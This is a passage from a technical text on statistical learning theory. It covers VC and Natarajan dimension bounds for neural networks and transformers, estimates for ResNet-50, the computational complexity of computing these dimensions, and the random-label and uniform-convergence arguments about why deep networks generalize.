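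The lower bound holds for some architecture of a given size, but others of that size may have a much smaller VC dimension. For example, suppose a network has one ReLU in each hidden layer and connections only between neighboring layers. The first unit computes one weighted sum of the input features. As this sum increases, the network's output either never falls or never rises, so the classifier is a half-space or gives every input the same label. For p features, the VC dimension is at most p + 1, even with a thousand layers. The digit-storing network also needs very precise weights. Each storage weight has 117 binary digits, while a standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant ones.

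### Sigmoid units

The sigmoid contains an exponential, so its output isn't a polynomial in the weights, and Warren's lemma doesn't apply. In 1995, Goldberg and Jerrum could report only that the VC dimension of sigmoid networks was finite, with no explicit bound. Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre found one two years later, using Askold Khovanskii's theorem on equations that contain exponentials. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which bounds the number of separate pieces in the solution set of a system of up to W equations in the weights. If q exponentials appear in the system, the logarithm of this bound contains a term of order q². With one exponential per unit in each equation, q is the number of units times W.

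For a two-layer network with u hidden units, this gives a bound of order u²W². *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) lists it next to a lower bound of only W log W. According to *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026), the upper and lower bounds for sigmoid-like units still don't match.

| Activation | Upper bound on the VC dimension | Some networks reach |
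|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL² + WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Sigmoid, two layers, u hidden units | u²W² | W log W |

The gap nearly closes if the inputs are whole numbers of limited size. Huang and Li study two-layer networks that must add up a list of numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed number. The networks receive the list as a count of how often each number occurs. If x is a whole number, then e^(wx) is the x-th power of e^w, so the exponential becomes a polynomial again if we treat e^w as the variable. For such inputs, the dimension of a two-layer sigmoid network is of order W, up to logarithmic factors. The same upper bound holds for sine units, even though their VC dimension is infinite if the whole numbers can be arbitrarily large.

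### From two labels to k

A network with k labels outputs one score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. In *Upper bounds on the Natarajan dimensions of some function classes*, Ying Jin proves that the Natarajan dimension of a ReLU network is at most of order k·p², where p is the number of weights below the output layer.

The label is determined by comparing the scores in pairs, of which there are k(k − 1)/2. Jin considers every on/off pattern of the hidden units, up to 2^p in total. For each pattern, the proof lists the polynomials that determine the hidden units and the comparisons between scores. It then applies a version of Warren's lemma to the whole list. The output layer can have up to p weights for each label, so there are up to p(k + 1) variables. The logarithm of 2^p contributes another factor of p, and the product is of order k·p². Jin asks whether the dependence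 on the number of labels can be improved.

It can, if we count regions layer by layer and use the actual number of weights. Let W now include the output weights. We fix m inputs and cut up the weight space as before, but stop just below the output layer. In each region, every score on every input is a polynomial of degree at most L in the weights. For each input and each pair of labels, we subtract the score of the smaller-numbered label from that of the larger-numbered one. If ties go to the smaller-numbered label, the signs of these differences determine the label of every input. There are m·k(k − 1)/2 differences, so by Warren's lemma each region contributes at most

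2 (e·m·L·k(k − 1) / W)^W

labelings. The logarithm of this is of order W log(mLk²/W), and the logarithm of the number of regions is at most of order WL log(mW). To N-shatter the m inputs, the network must produce at least 2^m labelings. So m is at most the sum of these two terms, up to a constant factor. The m inside the logarithms changes only the constants, and the result is

Natarajan dimension ≤ C · (WL log W + W log k)

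The number of labels, k, now adds a term to the bound instead of multiplying the whole bound. This term is never the larger one, because each label has at least one output weight, so k is at most W.

G-shattering m inputs also requires 2^m labelings, so the same bound holds for the graph dimension. For 1,000 labels, deriving a graph dimension bound from the Natarajan dimension bound would instead make it 47 times larger.

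Yang, Srebro and Li published this argument in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (June 2026) for a kind of transformer that includes ReLU networks as a special case. They also count regions first and then compare pairs of scores within each region. Their theorem is about *trace shattering*, in which a model either reproduces a whole reference sequence of tokens or deviates from it somewhere. If the model generates only one token, trace shattering is the same as G-shattering.

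We get a lower bound from the two-label networks that store labels in digits. We use such a network's output as the score of label 2, and give label 1 a score of 0 and every other label a score of −1 or less. If the output is below −1, label 1 still has the highest score. The new network N-shatters every set that the old one shatters. So for some architectures the Natarajan dimension is at least of order WL log(W/L), provided that the extra labels use only a small share of the weights. For two-layer ReLU networks, Huang and Li prove that the Natarajan dimension is of order W up to logarithmic factors. For a network with only an output layer, which is a linear classifier, Liu and Li's exact value is slightly below W, so the bound from counting regions is too high by a logarithmic factor.

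### Transformers

Current language models are *transformers*, which process a text as a sequence of T tokens. In their *attention* layers, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The network calculates a score for each pair of positions, and the *softmax* function makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

To avoid the exponentials, Yang and colleagues analyze *hard attention*, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score, or averages over several if they tie. Pairwise comparisons of the scores determine which positions are selected. Once we know the results of these comparisons and which ReLUs are on, the output is again a polynomial in the weights. Each set of attention scores adds on the order of T³ comparisons per input, but this number enters the bound only inside a logarithm. For two labels, the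 VC dimension is at most of order WL log(TW), and for some of these transformers it is at least of order WL log(TW/L).

The proof of the lower bound again stores labels in weights, but it also uses the text as a lookup table. With T = 1,025, the first 1,024 positions can list all the ways to label ten inputs. A weight then stores only the number of the right position, and one attention step retrieves a label from that position. Doubling the length of the table lets each lookup cover one more label. A single weight can hold one position number for every layer, so the bound also grows with L.

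These results also apply to chain-of-thought training. In the previous section, the number of examples needed to learn whole sequences depended only on the dimension of the next-token class. For transformers, that dimension grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Yang and colleagues consider a model that reads T tokens and generates T′ more, where only the last token has to be correct. Learning by choosing any transformer that reproduces every token of the training sequences takes on the order of WL log((T + T′)W)/ε examples, ignoring a factor of log(1/ε) and the dependence on δ. No other learning method that uses the same data needs substantially fewer examples in the worst case.

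With softmax, the known bounds are much weaker. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) bounds the VC dimension by counting parameters, arithmetic operations and exponentials. The number of exponentials grows as T², because every pair of positions has its own. Dooley and colleagues apply the method of Karpinski and Macintyre to softmax transformers with real-valued weights. Since the bound contains the square of the number of exponentials, it is of order T⁴ for a given architecture. Doubling the text length multiplies this bound by 16, but adds only a term of order WL to the bound for hard attention.

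Their lower bound for softmax transformers grows in proportion to T. It is not directly comparable with the result for hard attention, because the numbers that encode each token's position can change with the labeling here, while Yang and colleagues keep them fixed.

Even the loose bound of T⁴ shows that softmax transformers cannot perform some tasks. Consider all yes-or-no questions about a text of length T whose answers depend only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols, the number of possible combinations of counts grows like T⁵. The answer for each combination can be chosen independently, so the VC dimension of this class of questions also grows like T⁵. For long enough texts this exceeds the T⁴ bound, so a transformer of fixed size can't answer some of these questions, even with infinitely precise weights.

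### The numbers for ResNet-50

The output layer of ResNet-50, our running example, has 2,049,000 weights, which leaves p = 23,508,032 below it. The table compares each estimate of the dimension with the number of training images, 1,281,167. The first three rows leave out unknown constants.

| Estimate of the Natarajan dimension | Value | Per training image |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound k·p² | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 430 billion |
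| Upper bound WL log₂ W | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 25,000 |
| The same with effective depth 11 | 7 × 10⁹ | 5,400 |
| Upper bound from 16-bit storage | 4.1 × 10⁸ | 320 |
| Lower bound from the output layer | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 1.6 |

Counting regions layer by layer gives an estimate almost 18 million times smaller than k·p². The term W log₂ k would add less than 1% to the second row. The third row accounts for ResNet-50 having most of its weights near the output, with about 15 million in the last nine layers before the output layer. By a rough count, this makes its effective depth 11 instead of 50.

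These estimates ignore much of the architecture. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at many positions in the image. The upper bound still holds, because each shared weight counts as one variable in Warren's lemma and the larger number of units appears only inside the logarithm. But the bound does not account for how sharing restricts what the network can compute. The network also contains operations besides weighted sums and ReLUs, such as taking the maximum over neighboring positions, which add comparisons. The lower bound of order WL log(W/L) does not carry over to ResNet-50, because it holds for networks built to store digits.

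For a network on a real computer, counting bits gives a better bound than counting regions. With 16 bits per weight, W weights can represent at most 2^(16W) classifiers. A class of dimension m has at least 2^m classifiers, so each of the dimensions is at most 16W, or 409 million. Ignoring constants, counting regions would give a smaller bound only if each weight had more than about 1,230 bits, or about 270 if the effective depth is used.

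Liu and Li's result on linear classifiers leads to a lower bound for ResNet-50 itself. The output layer is a linear classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 labels, so it would N-shatter 2,048 × 999 − 1 = 2,045,951 inputs if we could choose the features freely. The earlier layers restrict the features, which can't be negative, for example. But suppose that for some setting of the earlier weights there is an image at which small changes to the pixels can move the features in every direction. This is plausible, since an image has about 150,000 pixel values. We can then shrink and shift the shattered set to fit into the range of features around that image, and adjust the output weights and constants to compensate. In that case, ResNet-50 N-shatters 2,045,951 images, if we treat weights and pixel values as real numbers.

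This already exceeds the number of training images in ImageNet. The graph dimension d_G is at least as large as the Natarajan dimension, so a uniform-convergence bound of order √(d_G/n) is above 1 before we include any constants.

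## What it would take to compute the dimension exactly

For a network the size of ResNet-50, the estimates in the last section range from about 2 million to tens of billions. To see why nobody simply computes the exact value, it helps to write the question in symbols, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". If h_w is the network with weights w, the VC dimension is at least d when

∃ x₁, …, x_d ∀ y₁, …, y_d ∃ w : h_w(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i

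*Indexing* (2026) states the definition in this form for classifiers with real parameters. We choose the inputs first, then choose weights separately for each labeling. The answer is "no" if every set of d inputs has a labeling that no weights produce.

The Natarajan dimension adds a choice of two different labels, aᵢ and bᵢ, for each input:

∃ x₁, …, x_d ∃ a₁, b₁, …, a_d, b_d ∀ s₁, …, s_d ∃ w : h_w(xᵢ) is aᵢ if sᵢ = 0 and bᵢ if sᵢ = 1

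The pattern "there is, for every, there is" stays the same, because we choose the candidate labels together with the inputs. But there are now many more combinations of inputs and labels to try.

### Twenty inputs and ten labels

Suppose we want to know whether a network with ten labels N-shatters one particular set of 20 inputs. Each input has 10 × 9/2 = 45 possible pairs of candidate labels, so there are 45²⁰ ways to choose the pairs, or about 10³³. For each choice, the network must produce 2²⁰ labelings, about a million. Checking them all separately would take about 10³⁹ attempts to fit the network.

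Many of these attempts would be repeats, since 20 inputs have only 10²⁰ distinct labelings. We could try each labeling once and store the result, but at a million fits per second this would still take about 3 million years. For a two-label network, the same inputs have 2²⁰ labelings, which would take about one second.

We can also abandon some choices of candidates early. If the network can't shatter three of the inputs with certain candidates, it can't shatter any larger set that includes those inputs with the same candidates. Anyone who already knows the right candidates can confirm a "yes" with a million fits. Confirming a "no" is much harder, because we must rule out every choice of candidates and then every other set of 20 inputs. ImageNet's training images alone contain about 6 × 10¹⁰³ such sets.

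*Computing the Vapnik Chervonenkis Dimension for Non-Discrete Settings* (2023) proposes an algorithm of this kind for two labels. It samples m sets of d points and runs ERM on all 2^d labelings of each set, which takes m · 2^d runs. If every run finds the lowest possible training error, fitting all the labelings of one set without error proves that the dimension is at least d. If no sampled set can be fitted this way, the dimension might still be at least d, because a set outside the sample might be.

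### When training fails

A successful training run proves that a labeling is reachable, since anyone can load the weights and check. If training fails, the labeling may still be reachable with weights that the algorithm did not find. For example, the one-parameter class sign(sin(ωx)) can produce any labels on the 20 inputs 2π/10, 2π/100 and so on, but ω then needs 21 correct digits. An algorithm that improves ω by small steps has almost no chance of finding them.

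To prove that a labeling is unreachable, we need an argument that covers all weights. For linear classifiers, linear programming either finds suitable weights or proves that there are none. Networks are harder. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) reviews results on fitting data with zero error. Linear programming can decide whether a single ReLU can fit the data exactly, but with two ReLUs the problem is already *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in *NP*, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Two-layer networks in general are probably harder still. These results don't automatically apply to shattering, because they are about matching target numbers under a squared loss, whereas a classifier only has to get the sign or the highest score right.

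### A class written out as a table

Complexity theorists have studied the question with all three quantifiers since the late 1980s. The answer depends on how we describe the class to the computer.

The most complete description of a class H is a table with a row for each input, a column for each classifier, and every label filled in. Since the VC dimension is at most log₂|H|, we only need to check sets of up to that size. Shinohara (1993) explains in *Complexity of Computing Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that this limit is why Linial, Mansour and Rivest could compute the dimension in time N^(O(log N)), where N is the number of entries in the table. This *quasi-polynomial* time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 classifiers, the dimension is at most 9, and there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of nine inputs. If we double the number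 of both inputs and classifiers, the limit rises to 10, and the number of sets of the maximum size grows by a factor of about 100,000.

A "yes" answer can be proved here by listing at most log₂ N inputs, each of which takes about log₂ N bits to name, so the proof is only about (log₂ N)² bits long. *On Limited Nondeterminism and the Complexity of the V-C Dimension* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1996) defines a class called *LogNP* for problems with proofs of about this length, and shows that computing the VC dimension of a table is *complete* for it, meaning it is as hard as anything in the class. LogNP lies between the problems solvable in polynomial time and NP, and most researchers think it differs from both. If the VC dimension of a table were NP-hard to compute, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

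The *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) is a standard conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be satisfied takes exponential time. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm computes the VC dimension of a table in time N^(o(log N)), so checking all small sets is close to the best possible method.

An approximate answer would be almost as useful, since the theory gives sample sizes only up to a constant factor. But Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, showed that getting within a factor of about 2 takes nearly quasi-polynomial time, assuming a randomized version of ETH. Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, showed that under a stronger form of ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of o(log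 N). Always answering 1, without reading the table, is already within a factor of log N, so under that assumption no polynomial-time algorithm improves on it by more than a constant factor.

Manurangsi's proof starts from the problem of finding a block of t inputs and 2^t classifiers in which every classifier labels every input 1. If the class shatters 2t inputs, such a block must exist, because 2^t of the classifiers label the first t inputs 1 and label the other t in all possible ways. The converse fails, because a table of labels filled with 1s contains large blocks but has dimension 0. So Manurangsi changes each label in the table to 0 with probability one half. A block of 1s then becomes a block of random labels, whose classifiers probably shatter at least t/2 inputs. An algorithm that approximated the VC dimension well could therefore detect large blocks, which researchers believe is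 hard.

The table may also have exponentially more classifiers than inputs, in which case it is faster to test every subset of the inputs. This takes time exponential in the number of inputs. Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues (2025), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension*, proved that this brute-force method is essentially optimal under ETH. They translate the problem of coloring a graph's vertices with three colors, so that no two neighbors match, into a VC dimension problem. They divide the vertices into small groups and create one input for each valid coloring of each group. They then choose the classifiers so that a shattered set with as many inputs as there are groups must contain one coloring from each group. Shattering also requires that, for any two of these colorings, some classifier gives the label 1 to exactly those two. Such a classifier exists only if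 the two colorings are compatible, so a shattered set of this size gives a coloring of the whole graph. They also found easier cases. For example, when only a few classifiers give each input the label 1, a faster algorithm finds a shattered set at most one input smaller than the largest.

*Complexity of Computing Generalized VC-Dimensions* (Shinohara, 1994) studied several dimensions of a table with more than two labels. Computing the graph dimension still reduces to satisfying a formula of length J with only about (log J)² variables, so its complexity is similar to that of computing the VC dimension. Computing another dimension, Ψ_*, is NP-complete. This dimension belongs to a family that *Characterizations of Learnability for Classes of {0,...,n}-valued Functions* (1993) introduced to cover many extensions of the VC dimension.

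The abstract of Shinohara's paper does not mention the Natarajan dimension, but we can determine its complexity with a short argument. An N-shattering class must contain one classifier that picks the first candidate everywhere and another that always picks the second. Naming these two columns of the table therefore specifies all the candidate labels. This adds only about 2 log₂ N bits to the proof of a "yes" answer, and the quasi-polynomial algorithm still works. The lower bounds also carry over because, as Hanneke and colleagues note, the two dimensions are equal when there are only two labels.

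### A class described by a circuit

Nobody could write out the table for a deep network. With 16-bit weights, ResNet-50's table would have up to 2^(409 million) columns. Schaefer (1996), in *Deciding the Vapnik-Cervonenkis dimension is Σ3 p-complete*, objected that tables leave out exponentially large classes that learning theorists care about, and instead gave the computer a more compact description of the class. This description is a logical circuit that takes the bits of an input and the bits of a classifier's parameters and returns the label.

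Even deciding whether the dimension is 0 is then NP-hard, as Manurangsi and Rubinstein observe. For any logical formula, we can build a class of two classifiers, one that returns the formula's value and one that always returns 0. This class has dimension at least 1 if and only if some input satisfies the formula.

Schaefer proved that computing the VC dimension exactly is complete for *Σ₃ᵖ*, the class of problems of the form "there is, for every, there is" with short strings and a condition that is quick to check. The definition of the VC dimension has this form, and the theorem shows that no general method can eliminate any of the three quantifiers unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are equal. Computing the Natarajan dimension is also Σ₃ᵖ-complete in this model, because the first "there is" can also range over the candidate labels, and the VC dimension is the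 special case with two labels.

According to Manurangsi and Rubinstein, Elchanan Mossel and Christopher Umans proved that, in this model, approximating the dimension to within a factor of almost 2 is as hard as computing it exactly. Approximating it to within a factor of about 2 is easier, because that problem is in a class called *AM*. In AM, a verifier with limited computing power puts random questions to a prover who has unlimited power but may lie.

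The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows why such questions help. The prover names m inputs and claims that the class shatters them. The verifier picks a labeling at random and asks for parameters that produce it. If the claim is true, the prover can always answer. If the VC dimension is below m/2, the lemma implies that fewer than half of the labelings are reachable, so the prover fails each question with probability above one half. The probability that it answers 20 questions correctly is then below one in a million. This is not a practical algorithm, because it needs an all-powerful prover. Mossel and Umans also showed that even a very rough approximation, within a factor of n^(1−ε) for a problem of size n, is as hard as anything in AM.

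### Arbitrary programs

No algorithm can tell, for every program that lists classifiers one after another, whether the listed class has finite VC dimension. However many classifiers a program has listed, later ones may shatter larger sets. *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Calvert, 2018) shows that this problem is complete for the third level of the arithmetic hierarchy. The halting problem is on the first level, so even a machine that could tell which programs halt could not solve this problem in general.

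Computability also limits which classes can be learned. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) defines the *computable Natarajan dimension* as the smallest m for which some program, given any m + 1 inputs with two candidate labels each, can output a choice of one candidate per input that matches no classifier in the class. With finitely many labels, a program can learn the class in the agnostic case if and only if this dimension is finite. For some classes the ordinary Natarajan dimension is finite but the computable one is infinite, so a finite amount of data is enough in principle, but no program can learn from it.

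### What this means for networks

A ReLU network of fixed size has a finite dimension that we can in principle compute, so the undecidability results do not apply to it. The condition v = max(0, s) means that either s > 0 and v = s, or s ≤ 0 and v = 0. The question "is the dimension at least d?" therefore becomes a statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every such statement by *quantifier elimination*, which replaces the statement step by step with an equivalent one that has fewer quantifiers. We can run this algorithm for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is "no". The algorithm does not cover sigmoid or softmax networks, whose formulas contain exponentials.

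The computation would take prohibitively long. We can remove the "for every" by giving each labeling its own copy of the weights, and then asking whether a single list of all these weights exists that produces every labeling. For ResNet-50 and only 20 inputs with fixed candidate labels, the list would contain 2²⁰ × 25,557,032 weights, or about 27 trillion unknowns. The running time of the known general methods grows at least exponentially with the number of unknowns.

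Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, survey problems of this kind. Problems that ask only whether suitable real numbers exist form a class called ∃ℝ, which contains NP. Training two-layer networks is complete for ∃ℝ. Computing the VC dimension of classes defined by polynomial inequalities belongs to a higher complexity class with three quantifiers. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow suspect that it isn't complete for that class, and they list its exact difficulty as open. One reason to think so is that the middle quantifier ranges over finitely many labelings instead of all real numbers. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) had already suggested the problem for study.

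With finite precision, a network is a circuit, so computing its dimension is a problem in Schaefer's model, though not necessarily one of the hard cases. A ReLU network with suitable weights can simulate any logical circuit, but this isn't enough to transfer the hardness proof to networks, because a network's hypothesis class includes all settings of the weights, and most of them don't simulate the circuit. No published theorem seems to establish how hard it is to compute the VC or Natarajan dimension from a network's architecture. The known lower bounds on the difficulty of computing the Natarajan dimension in general seem to be those that follow from the two-label case.

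Computing a dimension can be much easier or harder for particular families than in general. For linear classifiers, Liu and Li's formula gives the Natarajan dimension without any search. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, found exact formulas for the *Littlestone dimension* of intervals and unions of intervals. This dimension is the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time, and it is also hard to compute for a general table. Kranakis, Krizanc and colleagues (1994), in *VC-Dimensions for Graphs*, found that computing the VC dimension is NP-hard for the sets of vertices that form paths or trees in a given graph, and LogNP-complete for the neighborhoods of single vertices.

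### Measuring the dimension by experiment

Since exact computation is out of reach, some researchers have tried to estimate the dimension from experiments. In *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994) use the idea behind the ghost-sample proof. They take two data sets of equal size and look for the classifier whose error rates on them differ most. For two labels, ordinary training can find this classifier if we flip every label in one set and train on both sets together, because a classifier that fits the flipped labels is wrong on the original ones.

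If the class shatters all the inputs, the difference can reach 1. As the sets grow well beyond the VC dimension, the largest possible difference shrinks. Vapnik and colleagues measured it at various sizes and estimated the dimension by fitting a theoretical curve to the results. They tested the method on several types of linear classifier. In *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* (2000), Shao and colleagues got more accurate estimates by varying the number of experiments across sample sizes.

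Such an experiment measures something different from the VC dimension, because it uses inputs from one distribution, while the definition allows any inputs. On an island with only ten kinds of papaya, the memorizing lists would appear to have a small dimension, although it is infinite. The experiment also counts only the classifiers that training finds, so a low estimate for a deep network could mean that the class is small or that the optimizer failed. Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994), in *On the Effective VC Dimension*, treated dependence on the algorithm and the data as an advantage and built it into their measure of capacity. This measure gave them a much tighter bound on the gap between training and test error than the usual VC bound.

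A simpler experiment is to assign random labels to the inputs and see whether the network can fit them, which large networks often can. One success shows that the network can fit one of the 2^m labelings of m inputs, but shattering requires fitting all of them. A class that misses a single labeling of 1,000 inputs doesn't shatter them, yet it would almost certainly pass every random test we could run.

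Fitting random labels is still evidence of a large dimension. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a two-label class of VC dimension 473 or less can produce fewer than 5% of the possible labelings of 1,000 inputs. If a network fits one labeling that we drew at random after fixing the inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its dimension is at least 474. If the dimension were below 500, the probability of fitting 20 such labelings would be less than one in a million. This is the verifier's test from the circuit model, with the training algorithm in place of the all-powerful prover. Training can fail on labelings that the network can produce, so a failure doesn't show that the dimension is small.

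Overcoming these computational obstacles would not give a useful uniform convergence guarantee for ResNet-50. Even if we ignore constants, a bound of 0.1 would require a graph dimension of about 12,800. If the lowest estimate of 2 million is right, the dimension is far too large.

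## Whether uniform convergence can explain deep networks at all

Every uniform convergence bound we have computed for ResNet-50 is vacuous. An experiment from 2016 showed that, for several standard architectures, the largest gap between training and test error in the class is not much smaller than such bounds suggest, so loose proofs are not the reason. Uniform convergence can even fail in classes where every classifier is accurate, according to an argument from 2019.

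### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label with a random one and trained networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten categories, and networks with between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The ImageNet tests used a larger network, Inception V3. The table gives the percentage of labels that the networks predicted correctly when trained without regularizers such as *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

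| Network | Random labels, training set | Random labels, test set | True labels, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 100.0 | 10.1 | 82.0 |
| Small AlexNet | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |
| Inception V3 on ImageNet | 95.2 | 0.1 | 59.8 |

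Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. Regularizers did not reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

Nobody can predict a random label, so a network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels has a true error of about 0.9. The argument against uniform convergence then has four steps:

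1. Training on random labels finds a classifier in the class with a training error near 0 and a true error of about 0.9.
2. Any valid bound on the largest gap must therefore be at least about 0.9 when the labels are random.
3. A bound that depends only on the class, n and δ has the same value for the true labels, because relabeling the images changes none of these.
4. For a network trained on the true labels, such a bound guarantees only an error of at most 0.9, which is the error rate of random guessing.

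The third step doesn't cover bounds that depend on the distribution, such as those based on Rademacher complexity. But Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. If we randomize each label with probability one half, the images with intact labels and those with randomized labels are two random samples from the same source, about 25,000 each. Measured against the true labels, a network that fits the whole training set has an error of 0 on the intact images and about 0.9 on the others. Its true error must differ from one of these by at least 0.45. So even when the true labels define the errors, the class contains a classifier with a large gap between its sample error and its true error, and a sharper proof can't remove that gap.

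As we saw in the last section, fitting even one randomly drawn labeling is evidence of a large dimension. For the small Inception network, the exact bound on the number of labelings for k labels implies with 99% confidence that the DS dimension is above 44,800. The graph dimension is at least as high, so √(d_G/n) is at least about 0.95.

Memorizing n labels doesn't require a very large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p weights can output any n numbers on any n distinct inputs with p features. The network projects the inputs to distinct points on a line and, for each point, has a ReLU that switches on just below it. The lowest input switches on one ReLU, the next lowest two, and so on. We can therefore set the output weights one at a time in that order, each giving the next input its required value without changing the earlier ones. For the training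 images of ImageNet, this takes 2.7 million weights, about a tenth of the number in ResNet-50.

### A separate allowance for each classifier

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the data or on the classifier that training finds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these networks are simple. Wilson disagrees, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did."

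Wilson's main tool is the union bound with unequal allowances. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior P, which gives each classifier h in a countable class a probability P(h). We then allow h to be misleading with probability δP(h) instead of giving every classifier the same allowance. The allowances add up to at most δ, and solving Hoeffding's inequality for each h shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once,

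true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If P gives more probability to classifiers with short descriptions, a classifier that compresses to a small file gets a small bound, no matter how large the class is.

This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. A prior has to divide a total probability of 1 among the 10^50,000 labelings of the CIFAR-10 training set. Classifiers that fit a typical random labeling therefore get a probability of around 10^−50,000 or less, which makes the square root at least about 1.07. But a network that fits the true labels perfectly and compresses to 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, would have a bound of about 0.5. Researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds of this general kind for large networks.

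Wilson also argues that the behavior isn't unique to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A *Gaussian process*, an older statistical model, gives the same result as neural networks in the experiment with partly randomized CIFAR-10 labels. It fits every training label, and its test accuracy declines gradually as the share of random labels rises.

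The bound shows that a compressible network with low training error must generalize. It does not explain why training finds compressible networks, and Wilson describes why larger networks have a stronger compression bias as an open question.

### Bounds that grow with the data

Many researchers responded to the random-label experiment with bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights. These bounds still use uniform convergence, but only over the smaller class of networks whose weights are no larger than the trained ones. Zhang and colleagues had already found that the size of the weights can be a poor guide to test error. For a simple model that fits handwritten digits exactly, preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the weights from about 220 to 390.

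In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how such bounds change with the amount of training data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every image. The *margin* is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and training stopped when it was at least 10 for 99% of the training images.

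The bounds they tested have roughly the form

(product of the layers' spectral norms × distance from the starting weights) / (margin × √n)

with further factors for the depth, width and input size. A layer's *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

| Quantity | Growth with n | With 16 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | multiplied by 0.30 |
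| Distance from the starting weights | at least n^0.4 | multiplied by at least 3 |
| Product of spectral norms | n | multiplied by 16 |
| Norm-based bounds | at least n^0.68 | multiplied by at least 6.6 |

As the training set size n grew, the networks became more accurate but the bounds got worse. The VC bound is also vacuous, but it shrinks as n grows. Nagarajan and Kolter also tried measuring distance from a reference point other than the starting weights. This didn't help, because networks trained from the same starting weights on two independent samples also ended up farther apart as n grew.

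The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of images, so the experiment is evidence against particular bounds under particular training conditions. A better measure of the weights might still work. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is about whether any measure of the weights could work.

### A sample with its noise reversed

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has a signal and a large number D of noise features. In the simplest version, the signal is one number, 2/√n if the label is +1 and −2/√n if it is −1. The noise features are independent of the label and of each other. Each is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise vector is close to 32.

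The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the n training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signals reinforce each other, giving the signal a weight of 2√n. The noise weights are the sum of the n noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier returns the sign of the weighted sum of an input's features.

In this example, n = 10,000 and D = 10 million. The table shows the weighted sum multiplied by the correct label, so a positive total means a correct answer.

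| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | almost always right |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | wrong |

On a new example, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise weights and rarely outweighs the signal, so the true error is about 0.004%. A training example's own noise vector is part of the noise weights, which adds about 32 to its total. If we reverse the signs of its noise features and keep the signal and label, this 32 becomes −32 and the classifier is wrong. Let S be the training sample and S′ the same sample with all its noise reversed. The classifier trained on S has error 0 on S and error 1 on S′.

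Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same probability distribution as S. This makes uniform convergence fail even if we fit the class as closely as possible to the algorithm and the data. Nagarajan and Kolter let us discard any set of samples with total probability at most δ and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on the remaining samples. The bound then has to hold only for these classifiers on these samples.

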